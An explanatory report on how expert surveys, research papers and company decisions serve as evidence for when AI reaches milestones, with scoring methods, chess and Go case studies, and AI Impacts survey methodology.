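# Expert surveys, single research papers and business decisions as evidence of when AI will reach a milestone

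## The three kinds of evidence and how a forecast is judged

Forecasting AI progress means trying to predict when AI systems will first do something they cannot do yet. Attendees of the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI research in the 1950s, answered a poll about future progress, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) counts twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020. Evidence also comes from research papers, which report how far current methods get, and from companies, which invest in problems they expect somebody to solve. These sources often suggest different dates for the same milestone.

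The research group AI Impacts, which has since 2016 surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its latest round, the combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Someone who read technical papers instead would probably expect large changes sooner. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, found that the length of task they complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects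 by the late 2020s if that trend continues, and perhaps by late 2026 if a faster recent trend persists. Completing a week-long software project is still a long way short of doing every human task. The same review cites a 2025 count that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. That spending doesn't give a date for HLMI. It is easier to explain if the firms' leaders expect big returns well before 2042, but those returns need not come from HLMI.

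No single authority can settle when AI will reach a milestone. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of what five types of expert expect by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that each group has its own weaknesses. So it helps to be clear about what each kind of evidence contains.

An expert survey is a set of forecasts from many researchers who answer the same questions. Combining the answers, for instance by taking a median, produces an aggregate forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the forecast is a spread of probability over many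 years rather than a single date. The data mostly lack the respondents' reasons, so an answer of 2047 worked out from hardware trends looks the same as a guess. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. Other formats, such as Delphi studies, do collect reasons. In a Delphi study, the organisers circulate the participants' answers and comments before asking again, which is hard to do with thousands of people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who used the method to choose research priorities rather than to forecast dates, had 15 participants.

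A single research paper, by contrast, contains a result, the method behind it and usually some indication of what the method still fails at, all of which other researchers can check. It rarely contains a date, so the forecast is the reader's own guess about how long the remaining gap will take to close. The exception is the trend paper, which measures progress over time and extrapolates it to a date. That date is only as reliable as the assumption that the trend will continue.

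A business decision is an action that requires a company to commit or give up resources, such as building a data centre, forming a team, cancelling a project or handing staff work over to a machine. It comes without a date or an argument, so an outsider has to infer the company's reasons and what it expects next. As an example of the last kind, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Someone at OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth running, but the figure doesn't show why. An announcement differs from a decision because it doesn't require the company to commit resources. Anthropic's March 2025 prediction that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, was a forecast like any survey respondent's,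 except that Anthropic sells AI.

### Why a milestone needs a test

In this report, a milestone is a stated AI achievement with a test for whether and when somebody has reached it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly require any forecasting target to be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation. A recent poll shows the problem with a target that lacks such a test. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% said that nobody can build it. The sample is too small to tell us much about the field as a whole. But the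 respondents were given the same definition and still disagreed about whether AGI already exists, which different views of the future can't explain. Their answers couldn't be scored against any later event, because they would disagree about whether it had occurred.

A question can look precise and still be ambiguous about what has to happen. The AI Impacts survey asks when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents are to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. One of the tasks is superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds. A leading laboratory has little to gain from building such a player, so the task could still be undone five years after becoming feasible, or never be done. A laboratory might also succeed and not announce it.

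Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, faced this problem when he checked the 2016 survey against events. He points out that a task can be feasible even if nobody has done it. He therefore counted only public achievements and allowed a year for building the system. Since he was writing six and a half years after the survey, he scored the forecasts for its first five and a half. This approach is reasonable, but it still counts as failures the tasks that a laboratory could have done and did not bother with, and Levermore accepts that his count of reached milestones is probably too low.

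The same problem grows when the evidence concerns use in the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in products and workflows, and both from measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the delay for electricity doesn't predict the delay for AI. But because these stages can be far apart, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A survey question about feasibility concerns the existence of a capability, while a company that builds data centres is usually betting on deployment, so one has to check that their dates refer to the same thing before treating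 them as a disagreement.

### Scoring a probability

Whether a milestone arrives by 2042 cannot prove a forecast of "an even chance by 2042" right or wrong. To score the forecast, we pick a deadline, note the probability the forecaster gave for that deadline, and wait. This gives each forecast a probability and an outcome, which is 1 if the milestone came in time and 0 if it did not.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the milestones to which she gave a 70% chance arrive by their deadlines. Checking this takes many forecasts, because the outcome of a single 70% forecast is almost no evidence about calibration.

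The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. It is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a milestone that arrives, 60% to one that does not, and 20% to another that does not. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04. Their mean, about 0.14, is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. Giving 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything else scores 0. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than the 0.33 that a forecaster would average by picking each probability at random between 0% and 100%. Squaring the gaps penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a 90% forecast for something that does not happen scores 0.81.

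These reference values are useful but can mislead. If two of ten milestones arrive, a forecaster who said 20% for all ten is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, comfortably better than 0.25, but her forecasts don't help distinguish the two from the other eight. A forecaster who said 80% for the two and 10% for the others scores 0.016. A Brier score is therefore informative mainly when compared with other scores on the same questions, and the choice of questions matters a good deal. One published score for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than always answering 50%. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* attributes this figure to a small subset of questions and reports that the forecasts clearly beat naive baselines over all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI.

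Scores can also show which evidence a forecaster used well. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 for a year of AI predictions. He did best on subjects he knew and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few bullish experts or a vague sense that a subfield was "hot". This is one person's review of one year, so it can only suggest which kinds of evidence to examine further.

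Forecasts of the largest milestones cannot be scored yet. Sarma and colleagues stress that no forecaster has a track record on HLMI, because nobody has built it. Forecasters have to be judged on near-term milestones instead, and Levermore finds it unclear whether those who are accurate on these will also be accurate on distant ones.

### From a signal to a probability

A paper or an investment usually comes without a stated probability, so it has no Brier score. It can instead be judged by how far it should move the probability one already had. The likelihood ratio measures this by comparing how probable the evidence is if the milestone is near with how probable it is if the milestone is not.

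Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%. To see where a ratio could come from, suppose somebody lists fifty AI problems that were open in a given year and notes, for each, whether a promising paper had just appeared and whether a solution followed within five years.

| | Solved within five years | Not solved within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Promising paper | 8 | 12 |
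| No promising paper | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 40 |

Promising papers preceded 80% of the solutions and 30% of the failures, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. The prior odds are 10 to 40. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. This matches the count, since 8 of the 20 problems with a promising paper were solved in time. The absence of a promising paper lowers the probability from 20% to about 7%.

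The 12 papers that led nowhere within five years are false alarms, and the 2 solutions without a paper are misses. Both counts depend on the five-year window, which must be fixed beforehand because otherwise anyone defending a failed signal can say it was merely early. Lead time, the time between a signal and the milestone it pointed to, also matters. A press invitation to a demonstration is a very reliable signal, but its lead time of a week is too short for most purposes. Surveys fit into the same table if the first aggregate forecast that puts the milestone within the window counts as the signal.

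Now suppose that the person compiling the list had started from the ten solved problems and looked backwards. He would have found a promising paper before eight of them and concluded that a promising paper means a solution is coming. He would have missed the false alarms, which were promising papers on problems that are still open, because he looked only at solved ones. Famous examples are selected in the same way. The 2014 papers on neural networks that predict moves in the board game Go look like clear warnings to anyone who knows that a program beat a top professional in 2016. Whether they were good signals depends on how many papers looked just as promising at the time but were not followed by a breakthrough. The same applies to bets by companies, and to the one survey respondent who happened to name the right year.

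### Comparing signals at the same date

A later signal can draw on more information, so a fair comparison uses signals from the same date. The AI Impacts survey that gives 2042 appeared in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a statement by Anthropic that, as of November 2026, its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged. Concluding from this comparison that researchers are behind the times would blame them for not knowing what happened in the next two years. Forecasts can change a lot in that time. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the survey's even-chance year for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047.

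Which date to use depends on the purpose. One should use the day researchers answered to judge how well they forecast, and the day of publication to judge how much the survey helps its readers, counting the delay against the survey. Companies' decisions raise the same issue, since outsiders may learn of a commitment long after the board made it.

### Signals that share a source

Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a survey, a paper and an investment each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three are independent, given whether the milestone arrives within five years, their ratios multiply to 27 and the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. But if the survey respondents moved their dates because they had read the paper, and the company invested because its researchers had read it, the three are in effect one signal. The odds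 then become 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

Real cases lie between these extremes. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a researcher who plans by METR's published measurements. He assumes a doubling time of about four months and puts the results on a calendar, so his answer to a survey would largely repeat METR's trend. Sarma and colleagues describe a feedback loop in business, in which the firms that invest the most are often those that make the boldest claims about dates, and the claims and the spending reinforce each other. Research funding can also bring a solution closer, so spending can change the date it is supposed to predict.

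Sarma and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether the sources of evidence are independent. They argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, including surveys and prediction markets. Later they write that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. The second claim seems more accurate, though there is still some independence. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. The survey therefore reflects company opinion less, but it also leaves out some of the people who have seen unpublished results.

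The multiplication rule still works for dependent signals if the forecaster estimates how much more probable each new signal is when the milestone is near than when it is far off, given everything already counted. For a survey taken a month after a much-discussed paper, that means asking what the respondents knew besides the paper.

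## Chess and Go: what experts, papers and companies indicated beforehand

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. De Programmatica Ipsum's *Issue 076* (2025), a magazine issue on chess, quotes the score from the machine's builders. This milestone has a clear test and date, and a group of experts had forecast it eight years earlier. Published arguments and a corporate decision also come from about that time, so we can check all three kinds of evidence against one outcome.

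### The 1989 poll and Levy's graph

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. David Levy, a chess master, and Monty Newborn, a computer scientist, printed the answers in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. Jay Whitley, a reader, summarised them in the online discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). The mean of the answers that named a year was 2005. Whitley estimated the median as 2000 by looking at the printed list, so that figure may be slightly off. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building chess machines, answered 1994, Levy answered 2014, and David Cahlander answered "never".

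"Never" can't be averaged, so the mean of 2005 leaves out the most pessimistic answer. The mean is still later than the median because a few distant years pull it upwards. The median can count "never" as a late answer, which makes it the better aggregate forecast here.

Levy had already tackled the question in another way. In the year of his article *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), he took the ratings that programs had achieved from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line until it reached world-champion level, which it did in 1994. (A chess rating is a number calculated from a player's results. Somebody rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about three points out of four.)

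The poll's median was three years too late and the graph three years too early. The graph implied a wait of 8 years from 1986, and the actual wait was 11. The median implied a wait of 11 years from 1989, and it took 8. Averaging the two dates gives exactly 1997, but only by luck. The comparison is a little unfair to the graph, since its data stopped in 1985, while the people in Edmonton knew that a machine had beaten a grandmaster in 1988. Both were still good forecasts, given that as recently as 1984 a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

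Levy evidently did not believe his own graph. His personal prediction in 1989 was twenty years later than the date he had got from the ratings, and it was wrong by 17 years, while the ratings date was wrong by 3. He had some reason for caution, because in 1968 he had bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Robinson (1995) was still warning colleagues about the overconfidence that had made top computer scientists lose one bet after another to Levy. Perhaps Levy had become used to optimists being wrong, though he may also have had technical reasons.

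The wording of the poll left open whether the program had to win a match or only a game. When Whitley put the question to other chess enthusiasts in 1993, one answered 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match. Another answered 1993 and 2003. A third thought the match would never happen, because no champion would agree to one after losing a game. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 and the match fifteen months later. The ambiguity could therefore have changed the answers much more than it changed the date of the milestone. Robert Hyatt, a programmer who took part in the poll, recalled that he and the others had a match in mind.

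### Forecasts by people who built chess programs

Hsu and three other students at Carnegie Mellon University had built a chess machine called Deep Thought. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) explained why they expected Deep Thought's successor to beat Kasparov. A chess program examines its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, then scores the position at the end of each line. Searching one ply deeper, meaning one more move by one player, multiplies the number of positions by about six if the program skips lines that cannot affect its choice. Programmers had found in the 1970s that each extra ply added about 200 rating points.

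Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second, and the team planned a machine that would examine a billion. A thousandfold increase in speed adds a little under four plies, since 6 to the power of 3.9 is about 1,000, and four plies add nearly 800 rating points. That would give the new machine a rating of 3400, 500 more than Kasparov's record. The team thought the machine might win "perhaps as soon as 1992".

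Even as an earliest date, this was five years too soon. One reason is that the hardware was late and slower than planned. In 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, a fifth of what the team had announced. The other likely reason is that extra speed added less strength at the top than it had lower down. At 200 points per ply, Deep Blue's actual speed implies a rating of about 3200, at which it should have scored five points out of six against Kasparov, but it scored 3.5. Robinson, extrapolating from older measurements, estimated that above a rating of 2500 each doubling of speed adds only about 40 points, roughly half of what the Deep Thought team assumed. His figure would put Deep Blue near 2900, level with Kasparov, which fits the result better. The calculation is rough, because six games are too few to measure a rating and the builders had improved more than the speed.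 But smaller gains at the top could also explain why Levy's line reached the champion's rating too early.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who worked on game-playing programs at the University of Alberta, based his forecast on what the programs could not do. In the panel *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), he said he believed that the usual methods would be inadequate to defeat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still very easy to set up a position that a computer did not understand at all, even if the computer were a thousand times faster. Six years later a program built on those methods won. His colleague Tony Marsland, on the same panel, relied on expected improvements in hardware and predicted that the champion would lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within twenty-five.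 Marsland was right except about the length of the match, though allowing twenty-five years made the match prediction easy to get right.

Hyatt gave the most detailed argument for a late date. In 1989 he had answered 2000, as the median respondent did. Four years later, in the discussion that Phelps and Whitley took part in, he moved to 2010–2020 because of a problem he had studied for a couple of years, the isolated passed pawn. This is a pawn with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawn in its way. Sometimes it wins the game, and sometimes it is a burden that the player eventually loses. A human can usually tell which will happen, but a program would have to search far enough ahead to see the pawn appear, the pieces on both sides regroup around it, and the outcome, which was much too far. Two weeks before the discussion, Hyatt's own program had created such a pawn in a tournament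 game, tied up its pieces defending it and barely escaped with a draw.

Hyatt was right about the weakness, and four more years of close study had given him a better understanding of the programs. But his new forecast was 13 to 23 years too late, while his old one had been off by three. A program that does not understand passed pawns can still win a match if it gains more from its strengths than it loses through its weaknesses. Hyatt saw how this might happen. He wrote that Deep Blue's tactics would become nearly overwhelming if it could look 14 plies ahead, but he doubted that it would get there and expected Kasparov to survive the tactics anyway.

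One forecast from this period was right about both the date and the method. In June 1989 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* that known techniques and expected advances in hardware would plausibly produce a program able to defeat the champion in a normal match within ten years. He added that it would probably use special chess hardware, as Deep Blue did. But a reader in 1989 comparing McCarthy's ten years with Levy's twenty-five had no obvious reason to trust McCarthy more.

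### IBM hires the Deep Thought team

IBM started its chess project in late 1989, a few months after the poll and about seven and a half years before the win. By the summer of 1990, three of the four builders of Deep Thought had joined the company. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM wanted the recognition of defeating the champion, and the goal had begun to look reachable after two university machines beat respected grandmasters.

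An outsider could infer from IBM's decision that the company thought the chance of winning was worth the cost. The outsider could not tell when IBM expected to win, or even whether it thought a win was likely, because the publicity might have justified paying for even a small chance of winning. The decision was also not independent of what chess experts already knew, since IBM was reacting to the same games. IBM made the decision at about the time Kasparov easily won both games of an exhibition match against Deep Thought, in October 1989.

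Companies can also gain or lose interest in a field for reasons that have little to do with how close a solution is. McCarthy recalled that IBM did pioneering AI work in the 1950s, including a chess program, and then did nothing it called AI from 1959 to 1983. He blamed an internal power struggle, hostile philosophers and executives who worried that the public would find AI threatening. McCarthy was hardly neutral, and he admitted that a historian might correct him. But if he was even partly right, IBM's absence in those years was poor evidence that AI problems were hard.

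The decision mattered more for the resources it gave the project. The students had built Deep Thought with about $5,000 of seed money, and at IBM they were designing a system with 1,000 special chips. Anyone whose forecast in Edmonton assumed the resources of a university project should have moved the predicted date earlier once the news came out. Schaeffer and Hyatt knew that Hsu's team was at IBM and still expected a long wait, so they seem to have given the extra resources little weight.

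| Forecast | Made in | Champion loses a match | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's extended ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Poll, median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Poll, mean of the years named | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's own answer | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| McCarthy | 1989 | by 1999 | correct |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps as soon as 1992 | 5 years early |
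| Marsland | 1991 | by 2016 | correct, with a wide window |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

### Go before December 2014

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, July 2014) gave two reasons why the method used for chess fails in Go. A player often has more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, so the number of possible sequences of moves grows too fast. And a chess program can get a reasonable idea of who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces, but nobody had found a similarly simple formula for Go.

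The best programs used Monte Carlo tree search to make up for the lack of a formula. The program plays a position out to the end many times with more or less random moves, counts how often each side wins, and spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. Programs improved quickly after researchers began using such methods around 2005, but then progress slowed. By 2014 a program called Crazy Stone could beat a top professional if it started with four extra stones, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on Go programs themselves, expected to match the best humans "eventually" by adding a little knowledge to the random play. They gave no date and did not mention neural networks in their article.

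A WIRED journalist asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. He answered "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014), which quotes the WIRED article at length, recalls that Hsu had said much the same seven years earlier, in *Cracking Go* (2007). Hsu wanted to repeat what had worked in chess. His gut feeling was that a machine searching a trillion positions per second would be enough, according to prostoalex's *Cracking Go*, a post on the technology site Slashdot that quotes him. He thought Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role.

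Ten years from 2007 is 2017, and a program beat a top professional in 2016, so Hsu was almost exactly right about the date. He was wrong about the method, because the program used Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks. If forecasts were scored only on dates, Hsu would do well and Coulom badly, although Coulom understood the state of Go programs much better. Both said ten years, although they spoke seven years apart. Specialists may often say "ten years" when they expect success but can't yet see how it will come about.

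In May 2014, a commenter on the blog post asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. He added that this would not achieve state-of-the-art results. DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought that January, later used both in its Go program.

### What the two papers of December 2014 contained

Two groups independently published nearly the same idea within a month of each other. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) came from the University of Edinburgh. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) came mostly from researchers at Google and was already circulating in December 2014.

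Both groups trained a convolutional neural network, a type of program that had recently made great progress in recognising images. It processes small patches of an image, or here of the board, in many successive layers. Both networks were trained to predict the next move in games between strong human players. Maddison and colleagues used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games. Their network picked the human player's move in 55% of new positions, compared with 35% to 39% for some of the strongest Go programs. A co-author who was a 6 dan amateur scored about the same as the network. Clark and Storkey's network, which was not given the previous moves, reached 41% and 44% on two collections of games.

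A player who finds the expert move half the time and blunders the other half will lose, so both groups also tested their networks in games. The networks chose the move they rated most probable, without looking ahead. Clark and Storkey's networks won between 85% and 91% of their games against GNU Go, a traditional program, and the larger network of Maddison and colleagues won 97%. That network also played roughly level with Pachi, a strong program, when Pachi simulated 10,000 games before each move, but won only 11% of games when Pachi simulated 100,000.

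Maddison and colleagues reported that the network's main remaining weakness was that it sometimes seemed to misjudge which large groups of stones would survive. This is hard to judge from local patterns, because a group's survival can depend on a fight on the other side of the board. Tree search is good at this kind of problem, since playing a position out to the end shows which stones survive.

The network could in turn narrow the search. Its ten highest-rated moves included the expert's move 94% of the time, so a program could consider ten candidates instead of 250, or 100 combinations instead of 62,500 for a move and a reply. The network was far too slow to evaluate every position that the search reached, so Maddison and colleagues let the search run on while the network worked through batches of positions in the background. With 10,000 simulated games per move, the combined program beat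 the network alone in 68% of games, and with 100,000 it won 87%.

The combined program had beaten only its own network, and the papers report no games against professionals. The programs that the network alone could not yet beat were strong amateurs at best. But both groups had reasons to think that more computing power would help. A three-layer network had won 3% of its games against GNU Go, while the twelve-layer network had won 97%. Clark and Storkey had trained their best network for about four days on a single graphics card, and their larger networks had almost always been more accurate. A company with many graphics cards could train much larger networks for longer.

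Researchers had been trying neural networks on Go since the 1990s, and someone who took every such network as a sign of an early solution would have been wrong in 2003 and 2008. Clark and Storkey mention a 2003 network that consistently lost to GNU Go, and its makers concluded that predicting moves was not enough to play a strong game. A 2008 network predicted moves about as well as the best programs of the time, but according to Maddison and colleagues it could not play at any reasonable level. The 2014 networks were different because they played well without any search, so researchers could add search to a program that was already strong.

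### Who drew the conclusion, and how early

Some readers drew the conclusion within days. Erik Bernhardsson, a software engineer who had been experimenting with neural networks for chess, wrote about Clark and Storkey's paper in *Deep learning for… Go* on 11 December 2014. He was willing to bet "a couple of hundred bucks" that their network, combined with a deep search, would be the best Go program in the world. After talking to the authors, he thought the main change needed was to make the network evaluate positions instead of predicting moves.

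Four days later, MIT Technology Review published an article whose headline said that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players for the first time. The American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) quotes the article's conclusion that it was "only a matter of time". The magazine acknowledged that Clark and Storkey had not claimed this themselves. A forum post, *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*, quotes the early version of the paper by Maddison and colleagues, which already presented combining a neural network with tree search as a proof of concept. Anyone interested could therefore have known all the main ingredients by the end of the year.

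DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The papers came ten months before the match with Fan Hui and fifteen months before the match with Lee. Google did not announce the win against Fan Hui until January 2016, so that win gave outsiders only about six weeks' notice of the match with Lee.

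*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote on the eve of that match, describes how AlphaGo worked. A policy network suggested moves, as the networks of 2014 had, and a value network estimated who was winning, which was close to the change Bernhardsson had asked for. AlphaGo combined both with Monte Carlo tree search. The combination he had bet on was at the core of the program, though AlphaGo also learned by playing against itself, which went beyond his proposal.

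None of these readers named a year in which a program would beat a top professional. Bernhardsson's bet was about the best Go program, which could still have been much weaker than the professionals.

### What outsiders could infer from Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, 26 months before the match with Lee and before the papers appeared. But the purchase was much less specific than IBM's decision. IBM had hired people to build a machine that would beat the world chess champion. DeepMind was a general AI company, best known for a program that learned to play Atari video games, and Google could have had many plans for it. Someone who heard about the purchase at the time had little reason to change a forecast about Go.

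Its meaning became clearer in December, when the paper by Maddison and colleagues listed two of its four authors at Google DeepMind and a third at Google Brain, another of the company's AI groups. Outsiders now knew that Google was paying specialists to work on Go and that these specialists already had a promising method. Because the information about the company came from a research paper, the evidence from the company and the evidence from the paper were largely the same.

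Google's involvement mattered because Go programmers had always had few resources. Another comment on the May 2014 blog post cited the very small budget for Go research as a reason the date was hard to predict. Brundage reports that game-AI experts who met about a year before AlphaGo's victories became public generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort. DeepMind then put 15 to 20 people on the project. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics cards, more computing power than any earlier Go program had used. Brundage estimates that the smallest version DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one graphics card, was only slightly better than Crazy Stone.

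It is hard to know how much later the milestone would have come without Google. The method was also making progress at Facebook, where one or two researchers added neural networks to a Go program and improved it by two or three amateur ranks within a few months. But their program still played at the level of a good amateur in early 2016, and reaching Lee's level without a large company's backing would probably have taken longer.

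### Did experts miss Go by a decade?

When Google announced the victory over Fan Hui, its *AlphaGo* (2016) stated that experts had expected computers to need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. Brundage looked into this claim and knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of Go programs. (The AI Impacts survey has a question about Go, but it concerns a different milestone, a program that trains on no more games than a human champion has played.) Coulom had given a similar estimate, but others disagreed. Michael Bowling, who had led the development of a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage had also written before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic.

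Brundage's examples are the opinions of people he happened to know or read, so they are not a survey either. Coulom's forecast appeared seven months before the two papers and Bowling gave his after them, so Bowling may simply have been reacting to new evidence. Coulom might also have given an earlier date if asked again in 2015.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' progress and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. Progress slowed soon afterwards, and Brundage suspects a new calculation in early 2015 would have given a later date, though he doubts it would have been ten years away.

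| Forecast | Made in | Program beats the best players | Error against March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | about 2017 | about 1 year late |
| Yamashita's extended trend | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Coulom | May 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years late |
| Bowling | 2015 | by 2020 | correct |

Coulom's guess of "maybe ten years" allowed for an early success, though his error looks large in the table. If he meant an even chance within ten years, with the same chance in each year, the chance of success within the 22 months between the article and the match with Lee was 1 − 0.5^(22/120), or about 12%. Success by then would be only mildly surprising. Google's version, "at least another 10 years", leaves almost no chance of success by 2016. If Google had Coulom in mind, it turned his hesitant middle estimate into a minimum.

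## How a survey of researchers produces a date

AI Impacts has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers in four rounds since 2016, using almost identical questions each time. The best-known result is the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving. The organisers calculate that year from the answers to several differently worded questions, and some of their choices can move it by decades.

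### Who gets an invitation and who answers

AI Impacts writes to every researcher who has published at certain leading AI venues and whose address it can find. It used two conferences until 2022 and has used five conferences and a journal since. For the 2023 round, it found 20,066 addresses, but 1,607 of them failed. Of the people it reached, 15% answered at least one question.

A low response rate matters if people with unusual opinions are more likely to respond. To limit this bias, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts describes the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", pays respondents about $50, and sends several reminders to people who don't reply. It also looked up details about the people who never answered in 2023. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate, and they expect HLMI earlier than their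 colleagues do, so equal participation would have produced a slightly earlier date.

Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have dominated the sample. But most of the dates came from people who had not studied the question closely, and they spent only about 15 minutes on the whole survey.

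### Two ways of asking for the same forecast

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two forms. The fixed-probabilities form asks how many years it will take until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years form asks for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers whichever form they get.

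Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

| Fixed-probabilities form | Median answer | Fixed-years form | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different forms of the question. When asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the typical respondent answered 20. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the typical respondent answered 30%, and the median answer reached 50% only when the question asked about 40 years. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come almost entirely from the form of the question.

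When Grace and colleagues combined the answers from each form separately, the wait until a 50% chance was 17 years on the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years on the fixed-years form, which gives 2040 and 2057. The published year, 2047, lies between them because the survey merges both groups. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is not limited to one sample. One possible reason is that doubters can write 0% on the fixed-years form, while the other form requires everyone to name a year for a 90% chance. But nobody has shown which form better captures people's real expectations, and they may not have any.

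### From three answers to a curve

To combine answers about different years and different probabilities, the organisers first turn each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability density t years from now is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

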